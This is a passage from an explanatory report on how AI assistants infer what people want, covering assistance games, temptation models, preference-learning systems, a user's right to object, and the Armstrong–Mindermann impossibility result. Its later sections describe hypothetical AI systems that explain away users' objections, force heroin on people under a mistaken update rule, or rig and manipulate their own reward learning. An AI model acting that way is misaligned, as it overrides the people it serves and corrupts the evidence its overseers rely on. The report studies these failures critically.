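Assistance games have also been hard to solve at a realistic size. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier games mostly had about ten or fewer possible values of θ, while its own has about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both sides to learn good strategies over repeated rounds, though people would not necessarily use these methods.

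### Treating other acts as choices

To apply the same formula to a shove or an off switch, Jeon and colleagues ask what else the person could have done, and what each alternative would have meant for the robot's behaviour. They call an act a *reward-rational choice* if the formula describes it once those two things are filled in. For a robot moving across a room:

| What the person does | The implied options | What the robot compares |
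|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | The two routes | One route with the other |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route the person could have shown | The demonstrated route with all the others |
| Pushes the arm | Every push the person could have given | Its route, bent to fit this push, with its route bent to fit other pushes |
| Switches it off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here with carrying on |

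Spoken instructions are also evidence of what a person prefers, and a robot interprets them better when it considers what else the person could have said. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The robot can therefore infer that the person wants it to keep moving while avoiding the water.

Once the same formula gives every act a probability, a robot can multiply the probabilities together and learn from a demonstration, a push and a spoken instruction at once. It can also work out which kind of evidence to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. This makes sense because a demonstration compares one route with all the others, while a comparison can be chosen to test the exact point still in doubt. The kind of feedback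 a person chooses is also evidence. Someone who reaches for the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm has probably seen something alarming.

### False beliefs and temptation

The noisily rational formula treats mistakes as random, so they should cancel out over many choices. But many human mistakes are systematic, and an observer who sees the same mistake repeatedly becomes more confident in a wrong estimate of the person's preferences.

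Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for two such mistakes. The person may have false beliefs, for instance about which restaurants are open. They may also be inconsistent over time because they discount the future *hyperbolically*. A reward *d* steps away then counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* is the strength of the discounting.

This can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 16. Someone starts three steps from the donut shop and five steps from the café. The donut counts for 10/4 = 2.5 and the café for 16/6 = 2.7, so they set off for the café. Their route passes the donut shop. At its door, the donut counts for its full 10 and the café, two steps further on, for only 16/3 = 5.3, so they go in and eat a donut instead.

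This person is *naive*, meaning that they didn't foresee the temptation. A *sophisticated* person with the same tastes would foresee it, and might take a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. The model uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each of many combinations of values, beliefs, discounting and random noise.

In one test, the person ate at the donut chain twice and at the café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided the donut shop. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that they prefer donuts and has to treat the café trip as random error. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. The detour is strong evidence for this preference, because someone who simply liked donuts would have had no reason to avoid the shop.

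Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) also said that the person preferred the café, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The split does suggest that people weren't just counting meals, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts.

In the other experiments, judges considered why the person took each route. When 120 judges knew that the person was well informed and had chosen the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 judges did not have this information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher.

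Agreement with human judges shows that the model infers preferences somewhat as people do. It can't show that the model or the judges are right, because the figure on the map has no actual preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human guesses.

People's choices about which options to have later may reveal temptation more directly. Milli analyses an economic theory in which people first choose a menu and later, under temptation, choose something from it. If an observer ignores temptation, no number of choices from menus will reveal what the person wanted beforehand. Choices between menus can reveal it, as long as the person foresees being tempted. Recovering preferences over *n* items takes on the order of n² log n comparisons, or n log n for an approximation. So an assistant may learn more from which restaurant someone books than from what they order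 there.

### What recent systems learn from behaviour

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PROSE, a method for inferring how a person likes emails and summaries to be written. A language model attempts a task that the user has already done, compares its version with the user's, and revises a written description of the user's preferences. The model then tries again with the new description, for up to five rounds. Finally, PROSE splits the description into parts and drops any that the user's earlier samples don't support.

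In a test of PROSE, GPT-4o played nine users, each of whom supplied five samples. On a scale where 0 means writing with no knowledge of the user and 100 means writing with the true preferences, PROSE scored 73 and an earlier method called CIPHER scored 40. But showing the language model the user's samples without inferring any preferences scored 84, and giving it both the samples and the inferred preferences scored 88. The repeated comparisons accounted for much of PROSE's improvement, while checking against earlier samples added less than two points.

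The inferred descriptions were much less accurate than the writing. Another language model gave them an average score of 1.5 for similarity to the true preferences, which themselves scored 3.9. For example, the description for a user who wanted text in the style of a tweet might list separate rules about emojis and hashtags. An assistant can imitate what someone does fairly well without working out what they want. The description still has an advantage over a set of samples, because the user can read it and correct it.

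Sixteen people compared texts written for invented users and preferred the combined method to samples alone in 69% of comparisons. This is evidence that the method follows a given set of preferences, but not that it can infer the participants' own.

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people's own choices in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot arm hands ingredients to a person assembling a pizza, who may care about the order of the ingredients or how many clutter the table. The person can press buttons to approve or reject what the robot does, but may not do so often while busy cooking. The method, PIE, therefore also treats each of the person's actions as a noisily rational choice among the actions open to them. If someone puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot should probably hand over the cheese first.

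In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the final gap between estimated and true preferences was 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.15 with both. Assuming the wrong noise level for the person's actions made the estimates worse, especially when the robot treated an erratic person as careful.

Twenty-one real participants then each chose a preference from a list, so that there was a right answer, and made three pizzas. The gap was 0.85 with both kinds of evidence, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone, but these differences could be chance (p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues also calculated that a robot acting on the estimates would go against the person's preferences 36% of the time with both, 33% with actions alone and 47% with buttons alone. People's actions seem to have been at least as useful as their button presses, but it isn't clear that combining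 the two helped. The estimates were far worse than in the simulations, partly because there were fewer pizzas to learn from and perhaps because real people are not noisily rational in the way the simulated ones were.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called Coco that watches everything a person does on a computer. Coco takes screenshots, notes what the user is doing, infers what they are trying to achieve and decides whether to offer help. It uses an earlier system, General User Models, to turn its notes into general statements about the user. If the user accepts an offer, Coco counts that as approval, and if they dismiss it, as a mistake. Because Coco could otherwise avoid mistakes by never offering anything, it also looks back for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help.

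Ten people used Coco for a week. Shao and colleagues measured its timing with an F1 score, which combines the share of offers that were welcome with the share of needs it caught, and has a maximum of 1. The average score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. Six of the ten users got no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six got some later.

This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and it counted Coco as missing a need only when the user asked for help. If users asked less as the week went on, the score would have gone up anyway. The study also measured whether help came at a good moment, but not whether Coco was right about what users were trying to do.

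A larger test used four simulated personas and three small models. Training on each persona's reactions raised the models' F1 scores from 0.12–0.19 to 0.35–0.48. All three trained models beat versions that were only given the persona's description. This suggests that behaviour is a better guide than description, but a language model determined when each persona wanted help, so the trained models may have partly learned that model's tendencies.

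One of the researchers also used Coco for a week and examined the rules it had learned. By the second day, it offered help whenever "TODO" appeared on the screen. By the fifth, it did so only if the user was filling in the gap, not if they were scrolling through the document.

### Acts with several possible motives

Coco's trouble with "TODO" illustrates the main weakness of this approach, which is that one act usually fits several motives. Repetition doesn't necessarily separate them, and there is a proof that behaviour can't do so without further assumptions. In Evans and colleagues' experiments, judges easily came up with several explanations for a single walk to a café: the person was avoiding donuts, wanted a change, enjoyed walking or thought that the noodle shop was open.

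This problem doesn't appear in the dinner example because the example allows only two possibilities. Suppose instead that 10% of people are vegetarian, another 10% always order the cheapest dish, and the remaining 80% order meat-free 30% of the time. At this restaurant the cheapest dish is always meat-free. After two meat-free orders, multiplying each group's share by its probability of making those orders gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072, so the probability that the person is vegetarian is 37%, compared with 55% in the original example. After four orders it is 48%, compared with 93%. It can never exceed 50%, however many dinners the assistant observes, because vegetarians and people who choose the cheapest dish order identically here.

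It would help to see the person order at a restaurant where the cheapest dish contains meat. If they still order meat-free, that rules out thrift, and after two earlier orders the probability of "vegetarian" rises to 82%. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general version of this for one kind of noisy behaviour: seeing the same person act in sufficiently different environments can determine a reward function that a single environment leaves ambiguous. An assistant seldom gets to choose where people eat and may wait a long time for the right restaurant, but it could also ask the person directly.

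## Treating the person's own word as decisive

An assistant that asks a person what they prefer must decide how much weight to give the answer. So far, this report has treated the answer as one more piece of evidence, though often a strong one. Others see the assistant's estimate as a placeholder until the person speaks, one the person can cancel without proving anything or giving a reason.

These approaches usually give similar results. In the dinner example, the remark "I'm not vegetarian" cut the probability of "vegetarian" from 55% to about 2.5%, and treating the remark as decisive would cut it to zero. But suppose the person says this after six meat-free dinners instead of two. For "vegetarian", the product is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. For "not vegetarian", it is 0.9 × 0.3⁶ × 0.98 = 0.00064. An assistant using Bayes' rule would then be 76% sure that the person is vegetarian, despite the denial.

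Four separate arguments support taking the person's word anyway. They apply to competent adults deciding matters that are mostly their own business, such as what they eat. Some hold up much better than others if the assistant does predict better than the person.

### Do people know best what they want?

According to the principle of *first-person authority*, people can normally say what is in their own minds better than anyone else can. John Stuart Mill (1859) argues in *On Liberty* that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than others can. The assistant has seen six orders, while the diner remembers many other meals and usually knows why she chose them.

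This argument depends on accuracy, so it fails wherever the assistant is more accurate than the person. People sometimes misreport their own preferences, and an assistant with years of someone's messages may have information about them that they have forgotten.

Predicting what people do is different from knowing what they want. A daily smoker, for example, may wish to quit. To test whether an assistant knows what the smoker wants, we would need something to check its estimate against, and the obvious choice is what the smoker says after thinking about it. So even the claim that an assistant knows someone's preferences better than they do will often depend on what that person says at some other time.

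Another version of first-person authority doesn't depend on accuracy. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people often answer questions about their own attitudes by making up their minds, rather than by observing themselves. When a waiter asks what a diner would like, the diner looks at the menu and chooses. An assistant might have known that the diner would choose the risotto, but a prediction isn't an order, however accurate it is. This version applies best to decisions, and less well to a statement like "I would enjoy that film", which is itself a prediction.

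### The right to make mistakes

The argument from autonomy is that the choice belongs to the person even when they are mistaken. Mill accepts that people make mistakes about their own lives, but thinks these mistakes do much less harm than letting others force them to do what is supposedly good for them. His argument rests partly on a claim about consequences, which a good enough predictor could weaken.

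In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg offers a version that doesn't rely on consequences in this way. He compares a person's authority over their own life to a country's sovereignty over its territory. We don't usually think a country loses its independence because its neighbour would govern it better. Similarly, a diner doesn't lose the right to choose her dinner because software would choose a better one.

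Better predictions affect this argument the least of the four. Its drawback is that the assistant must sometimes help people do things they will regret. That seems clearly acceptable when the choice is what to eat for dinner, but harder to accept when the mistake is permanent.

### Explaining objections away

An assistant that may discount objections can explain away any of them. Suppose the diner says "I'm not vegetarian" after two meat-free dinners, and the assistant decides that she is embarrassed. It now assumes that 90% of vegetarians in her position would deny it, instead of 2%. The products become 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "vegetarian" and 0.081 × 0.98 = 0.079 for "not vegetarian", so the probability that she is vegetarian is 53%, compared with 55% before she spoke. The assistant has followed Bayes' rule at every step and has learned almost nothing from her answer. If it assumed that vegetarians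 deny it more often than other people do, her denial would raise the probability that she is vegetarian.

Psychoanalysts faced the same complaint. In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Sigmund Freud discusses a critic who said that analysts can never be wrong, because they treat a patient's agreement with an interpretation as confirmation and disagreement as resistance. Freud replied that analysts take neither answer at face value and look for indirect confirmation in what the patient says later. That is sensible in principle, but the analyst still decides what counts as confirmation.

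It would help if the assistant had to commit to its likelihood model before hearing the person's answer. The model could still be bad, though, especially if the assistant's owner earns money from the suggestions.

Better predictions weaken this argument but don't defeat it. A very accurate assistant would discount the right objections, and in formal models a robot that always obeys an error-prone person can do worse than one that sometimes doesn't. But a less accurate assistant might be just as confident, and the person talking to it can't easily tell the difference. Someone else would need to check how often the assistant had been right when it contradicted people about this kind of preference.

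### Correction and trust

People have more reason to trust a model of themselves if they can correct its errors. Letting them see what the system has concluded about them also gives developers a reason to be careful. Better predictions leave fewer errors to fix, but the remaining ones probably fall mostly on unusual people, who still need a way to correct them.

However, a company could gain a lot of undeserved trust by offering a control that hardly does anything. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference.

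### What each objection requires

Treating the person's word as decisive has different results for the three kinds of objection. Suppose the person makes one of them after two meat-free dinners:

| Objection | What the assistant does | Probability of "vegetarian" it then acts on |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't want that." | Withdraws the risotto | 55% |
| "I'm not vegetarian." | Deletes the inference | 0% |
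| "Don't draw conclusions about me from my orders." | Stops using the orders as evidence | 10% |

Withdrawing a suggestion is easy. The person doesn't owe the assistant a reason, and a refusal tonight shouldn't become a permanent ban on mushrooms.

If the assistant deletes the inference "vegetarian" but keeps the two orders, it will get 55% again the next time it does the calculation, so it has to store the person's correction and give it priority over the calculation. It also has to drop anything that followed from the inference, such as a plan to suggest a vegan cookbook.

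The 0% in the table is a rule about what the assistant may act on, so the assistant doesn't have to be certain. It can still notice that the person has ordered two meat-free dishes and suggest another. If the person orders ten more, the assistant should look for other explanations, such as price or a liking for vegetables. It could reasonably ask again after a year, since people change their diets.

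If the person objects to inferences from their orders, the assistant should return to the estimate it would have had without the orders, which is 10%. It could still remember the orders if the person agrees, for instance to repeat one on request. It can mention once that its suggestions will probably get worse, but the person is entitled to accept that.

This could be dangerous if the orders suggested, say, a peanut allergy. The assistant can often avoid the conflict by giving everyone the same warning. If it tells all diners which dishes contain peanuts, it doesn't need to infer who is allergic.

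### Scrutable user models

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has worked for decades on user models that people can inspect and correct, which she calls *scrutable*. In *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (1995), she describes software that keeps the evidence for each item in a user's model, along with the source of that evidence, such as something the user said, something they did or a stereotype. When an application requests a value, a component called a *resolver* works it out from the evidence.

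This design can handle the objections above. A correction can stay on the list as evidence, and a resolver can rank the user's own statements above everything else. If the user objects to inferences from a particular source, the resolver can ignore that source. Grundy also kept reasons for its conclusions, but used them mainly to work out what to ask after a rejection, whereas Kay wanted users to be able to inspect the evidence at any time.

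This only helps if they look. Marek Czarkowski and Kay titled a 2006 paper on teaching software *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control over Adaptivity, Even If They Are Not Quite Ready for It Yet*. Showing the reason next to the suggestion ("because you ordered two meat-free dishes") would probably reach more people than a separate page.

Language models also make some assumptions about a user that are not recorded in any list the user can check. Neplenbroek and colleagues could detect some stereotypes only by probing the models' internal activity. Even if a user corrected every stored note, the model could still be making wrong assumptions about them.

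### Legal rights to object

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a limited legal right to object to profiling, which includes using software to analyse or predict their personal preferences. Under Article 21, an organisation has to stop profiling a person for direct marketing whenever they object. This applies, for example, to a restaurant chain that uses someone's orders to send them vegetarian offers.

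The right to object is weaker for other profiling. If an organisation relies on its "legitimate interests" or on a public task, the person has to object on grounds relating to their own situation. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Article 21 doesn't apply if the organisation relies on the person's consent, which they can withdraw, or needs the data to carry out a contract with them. The contract exception could matter a lot for an assistant that someone pays to learn their tastes.

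The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but it is hard to prove that a prediction is inaccurate. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European law gives people much stronger protection for the data they provide than against what organisations infer about them. In one of their examples, a 2014 case about residence permits, the EU's highest court ruled that applicants could see the personal data in their files, but that officials' legal analysis of their cases was not personal data.

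Wachter and Mittelstadt propose extra protection against high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify and either invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation. Before using one in an important decision, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

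A guess about someone's diet from two dinners would fail the reliability test, although the choice of a restaurant matters little. A guess about their religion from the same dinners would be more serious. But this proposal doesn't make the person's word decisive, because an organisation could still defend an inference as reasonable. It would be less help to the people in the study by Monteiro and colleagues who were uncomfortable with inferences they agreed were accurate.

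### Memory controls

Chatbot users are more likely to encounter these ideas as memory settings. By late 2025, both ChatGPT and Claude let users see and delete what the assistant had stored about them, turn memory off, or start a chat that wouldn't add to its memory.

A user can reject an inference by deleting the stored note, but the assistant may be able to make the same inference again from old conversations. In its guidance for ChatGPT, OpenAI told users to also delete the chat where they had shared the information if they wanted to remove it fully. Turning memory off does more to stop new inferences, but it also removes useful memories. Someone who wants an assistant to remember their work but not their family needs finer control. Users also have to find the notes they didn't ask for, which made up nearly all of the notes in the data that Dash and colleagues collected.

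Users also need to know whether a control has worked. OpenAI addressed this in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its GPT models to behave. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), GPT should not say it has saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. It should also answer fully and accurately when users ask how it used what it knew about them.

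### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, which includes a fair amount of guessing about users. Askell and Carlsmith, its lead authors, tell Claude to consider what a user is asking for, the goal behind the request, any standards the user hasn't stated, the user's right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. Users might not mention some of these standards even if asked about their goals. For example, someone who wants help with code probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language.

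Askell and Carlsmith also limit this guessing. Claude shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it shouldn't ask more than necessary during simple tasks. If the user wants to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can raise its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

OpenAI also wants its models to understand intentions as well as instructions, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. But its Model Spec warns more explicitly that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. GPT can point this out and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually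 decide as a decision the user has already made. This is close to Moran's distinction between predicting a choice and making one.

The Model Spec also has rules about evidence from earlier conversations. Cornelißen reports that GPT should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. If a user says "book the steakhouse", GPT should book it, however many meat-free dinners the user has had before. GPT should also ask before acting when a mistake would be costly. For example, an agent that pays someone's bills automatically should check with them if the bank details on a bill have changed.

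The two companies' documents would often lead to the same behaviour. With the angry email, both models should raise the problem and then leave the decision to the user. Anthropic seems to give Claude somewhat more room to act on its own view of a user's long-term interests. Askell and Carlsmith say that it is fine for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This is fairly gentle, but it depends on Claude's guess about what the person would endorse.

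Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example seems to have an obvious answer, since few people would mind a quick warning. A harder case would be a user who had already said, "Stop telling me to calm down," where GPT should stop if the user's word is decisive.

Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes its aim as keeping people in meaningful control of superintelligence. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model therefore couldn't justify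 breaking a rule by guessing that the user would have wanted the result. This limits how a model may act on its guesses about what a user wants, but doesn't help make those guesses more accurate.

All of this describes what the companies want their models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge this. Microsoft had not used its draft in training at the time of publication, and it plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

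### Embarrassment, impulse and addiction

Critics can point out that people may object out of embarrassment, on impulse or to protect an addiction. An assistant that always takes their word may then help them do something they don't really want.

Embarrassment is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose a vegetarian wants to avoid a fuss at a business dinner, so she says she isn't vegetarian. If the assistant overrules her and asks the restaurant for a special menu, it causes the fuss she was trying to avoid. The assistant can instead treat her statement as an instruction for that evening, without believing it, and choose a restaurant that has good food for everyone.

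Giving people time to change their minds often helps with impulsive choices. EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason. This protects people from their impulses without letting anyone else decide what they should have bought. An assistant could similarly wait a few minutes before sending an angry email, as long as the user knows about the delay and can skip it.

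Addiction is harder because the person's own statements may conflict. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who wants to take a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The second want is a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. If the addict asks an assistant on Monday to keep them away from the drug and on Friday to stop interfering, treating the person's word as decisive doesn't settle which request the assistant should follow.

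One answer is to let people bind themselves in advance. In Britain, people can use the GAMSTOP service to exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel early. The restriction still comes from the person's own word, given when they were thinking about their gambling as a whole. An assistant could honour a similar request. But it shouldn't act as if someone had made one because it suspects an addiction, or it will again be able to explain away the person's objections.

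Some people are unable to make a particular decision, but in English law the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves. Anyone who claims otherwise has to show that the person can't understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a decision. An unwise decision isn't enough on its own. An assistant needs the same safeguard, or it could treat any disagreement with its estimate as a sign of poor judgement.

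The assistant can usually advise against a choice without overriding it. Mill's example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a stranger may pull him back, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the stranger should warn him and then let him decide. Mill makes exceptions for children, and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

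If a diner asks for steak, the assistant can remind her that she felt ill after the last one. If she still wants it, the assistant should order it. Ordering risotto instead, or falsely claiming that the steak had run out, would override her choice. Putting the steak at the bottom of a long list or repeating the warning five times would be less blatant, but would still pressure her. A reasonable test is whether, after hearing the advice once, she can get the steak about as easily as before.

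## Why behaviour alone cannot fix what someone prefers

Suppose the diner hears the warning and orders the steak anyway. She may want it, or she may be giving in to a craving she would rather not have. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an assistant cannot tell which from her behaviour alone, however long it watches. It also has to assume something about how she gets from what she wants to what she does.

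Their proof gives the observer every advantage. It already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn from their behaviour. The proof then divides the person into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, mistakes and biases. If π is the person's behaviour, any pair for which

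p(R) = π

explains it perfectly.

### One order, several explanations

Take a menu with only steak and risotto, and someone who always orders the risotto. Here are three explanations:

| | What the person values | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Risotto over steak | They pick the best option |
| Anti-rational | Steak over risotto | They pick the worst option |
| Indifferent | Neither | They follow the rule "order risotto" |

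All three explanations predict the same orders, but they imply different things about what would please this person. In fact, any reward function fits the observed behaviour, even one that depends only on the number of forks on the table, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

Watching the person in other restaurants can help to separate a vegetarian from someone who orders the cheapest dish, but it can't rule out that the person is anti-rational, because an anti-rational person would be just as anti-rational in the next restaurant. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a robot does for the person, some reward function that fits the evidence gives the robot at least half the worst possible loss.

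The dinner example shows how much work the assumptions do. Imagine a backwards world where the two groups have swapped habits: vegetarians order meat-free dishes 30% of the time and everyone else always does. An assistant thinks this world and the ordinary one are equally likely, and that 10% of people are vegetarian in either. After two meat-free orders, its calculation is:

| | Vegetarian | Not vegetarian |
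|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.0405 |
| Backwards world | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0045 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 |

The probability of "vegetarian" is 0.0545/0.545, which is still 10%, and it will stay there whatever the person orders. If the assistant gives the backwards world only a 1% chance, the estimate can rise, but no number of meat-free dinners will take it above 92%.

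People's orders alone can't rule out that they order the opposite of what they want. We're confident that they mostly order what they want, but that confidence must come from something other than their orders.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A standard prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program length.

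Favouring simpler explanations hardly separates the right explanation from its exact opposite. The opposite puts a minus sign in front of what the person values and another in front of how they choose. The two signs cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. If each sign adds one bit to the description, the right explanation is only four times as probable as the opposite one. Even if these were the only two candidates, there would be a 20% chance that the person wants the opposite of what the assistant inferred.

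Some absurd explanations may be simpler than the right one. Any complete explanation of a person has to produce their behaviour, and a program that does this needs only a few more symbols to add "and they value doing exactly that" or "and they value nothing". A realistic explanation also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and how large they are. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to cover why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem.

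The argument that the right explanation is more complex is not a proof, and it could be wrong. If human brains work by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for someone's behaviour might already separate goals from mistakes correctly. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program too. The argument also seems to count against relying on simplicity in physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet physicists rely on simplicity successfully.

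I think this objection weakens the argument about absurd explanations but not the one about minus signs. Physicists mostly want predictions, but an assistant could predict the diner's behaviour perfectly and still not know whether to encourage her.

### A prior needs an update rule

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020), Armstrong argues that giving an AI a prior over human preferences is of little use without a rule for updating it, and that finding the rule is almost the whole problem. In the dinner example, two assistants could both start at 10% and see the same two meat-free orders, but the one using the ordinary rule would rise to 55% while the one using the backwards rule would fall to 1%.

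What the AI needs is a *joint prior*, which assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences and behaviour:

P(R, π) = P(R) × P(π | R)

The second factor is the likelihood model, which realistically has to cover far more than two kinds of diner. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (Armstrong, 2020) describes someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, recommends it to friends and comes back for more. This is normally strong evidence that they like it, but not if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant, or if the owner is their probation officer. If the owner is their child, it is weak evidence for a different reason.

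Assistance games usually assume that people know what they want and pursue it with some random errors. Armstrong objects that this assumption is false. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that in some settings an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences. People also change how they choose as they gain experience. Most methods assume that they don't, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption.

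### The heroin example

If an AI uses a false rule to infer preferences from behaviour, better information can make it behave worse. In *Heroin model* (2016), Armstrong describes an AI that can either force heroin on someone or leave them alone. The person will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and will moderately avoid it otherwise.

The AI scores outcomes from −2 to 2. It starts with a 45% probability that the person strongly dislikes heroin and a 45% probability that they mildly dislike it. Even if the remaining 10% all goes to "strongly likes heroin", the expected value of forcing it on them is

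0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

and the expected value of leaving them alone is +1.15. The AI sensibly leaves them alone.

Now suppose the AI learns how people react to heroin before it acts. It assumes that people are rational, and only one preference on its list fits both reactions. A person with that preference strongly wants heroin if someone forces it on them, and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Given that preference, forcing heroin on them is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1, so the AI forces heroin on them. Its predictions of their behaviour are now perfect, so no further observation will correct it.

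If the AI had assumed that forced heroin overwrites what people want, it would have learned nothing about their original preferences from the craving and would still have left them alone. Both assumptions fit the behaviour equally well.

A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that the person never chooses whether the AI injects them, so their behaviour can't show whether being injected is worth 2 to them or 1,000 less than that. An AI with a slightly different prior would refuse to inject them. Armstrong had treated the intense craving as a sign that heroin was worth a lot, but accepted that it could equally be a sign that going without was terrible. So the model doesn't show that such an AI will always force heroin on people. This is hardly reassuring, because the AI's decision depends entirely on assumptions that no behaviour could test.

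### Can an agent rig its own learning?

An AI that creates a craving and then satisfies it seems to be cheating. Rohin Shah argued in the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that this depends on how the AI is built.

Suppose one part of the AI, the estimator, infers preferences by a fixed rule, and another part, the actor, tries to get a high score from the estimator. If the actor understands the world better than the estimator does, it can rig the estimate and raise its score by giving people heroin, so that the estimator infers that they love it.

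A single agent that uses Bayes' rule can't expect to gain in this way. Before it sees any evidence, the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal its prior. In the dinner example, the first order has a 37% chance of being meat-free, which would raise the probability of "vegetarian" to 27%, and a 63% chance of containing meat, which would lower it to zero. The average is 0.37 × 0.27, or 10%, the same as the assistant's prior. The assistant can choose a restaurant where it will learn more, but it can't expect any choice of restaurant to raise the probability that the person is vegetarian.

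Armstrong replied that honest updating can lead to the same behaviour as rigged learning. Suppose an AI has to find out whether someone wants cake or death, and death is easier to provide. An AI that rigs its learning will trick the person into saying "death", but so will one that sincerely believes people want whatever they end up saying. Some real preferences look rather like this. For example, an AI that knows an operation would help a patient, but can't operate without consent, has a reason to persuade them.

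Shah replied that the argument was only about rigging relative to a given prior, and agreed that an AI that explains everything people do as rational would probably be unsafe. Armstrong acknowledged the misunderstanding, and little disagreement remains. A single Bayesian agent can't expect to rig its learning as judged by its own joint prior, but that prior may be terrible.

The agent also has to be learning about something it can't change. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, warn that an agent which learns its goal while pursuing it may manipulate the learning process. For example, an agent might start with even odds on whether its goal is cake or death, then believe whatever the programmer tells it. This resembles a prior with an update rule, but the agent can influence what the programmer says.

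Even without rigging, an agent needs to know which changes in people's preferences are acceptable. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might love them after a few tries, and most of us would let an agent suggest trying one. We wouldn't let it suggest heroin, even though the person might approve afterwards in both cases.

### Building preferences from mental models

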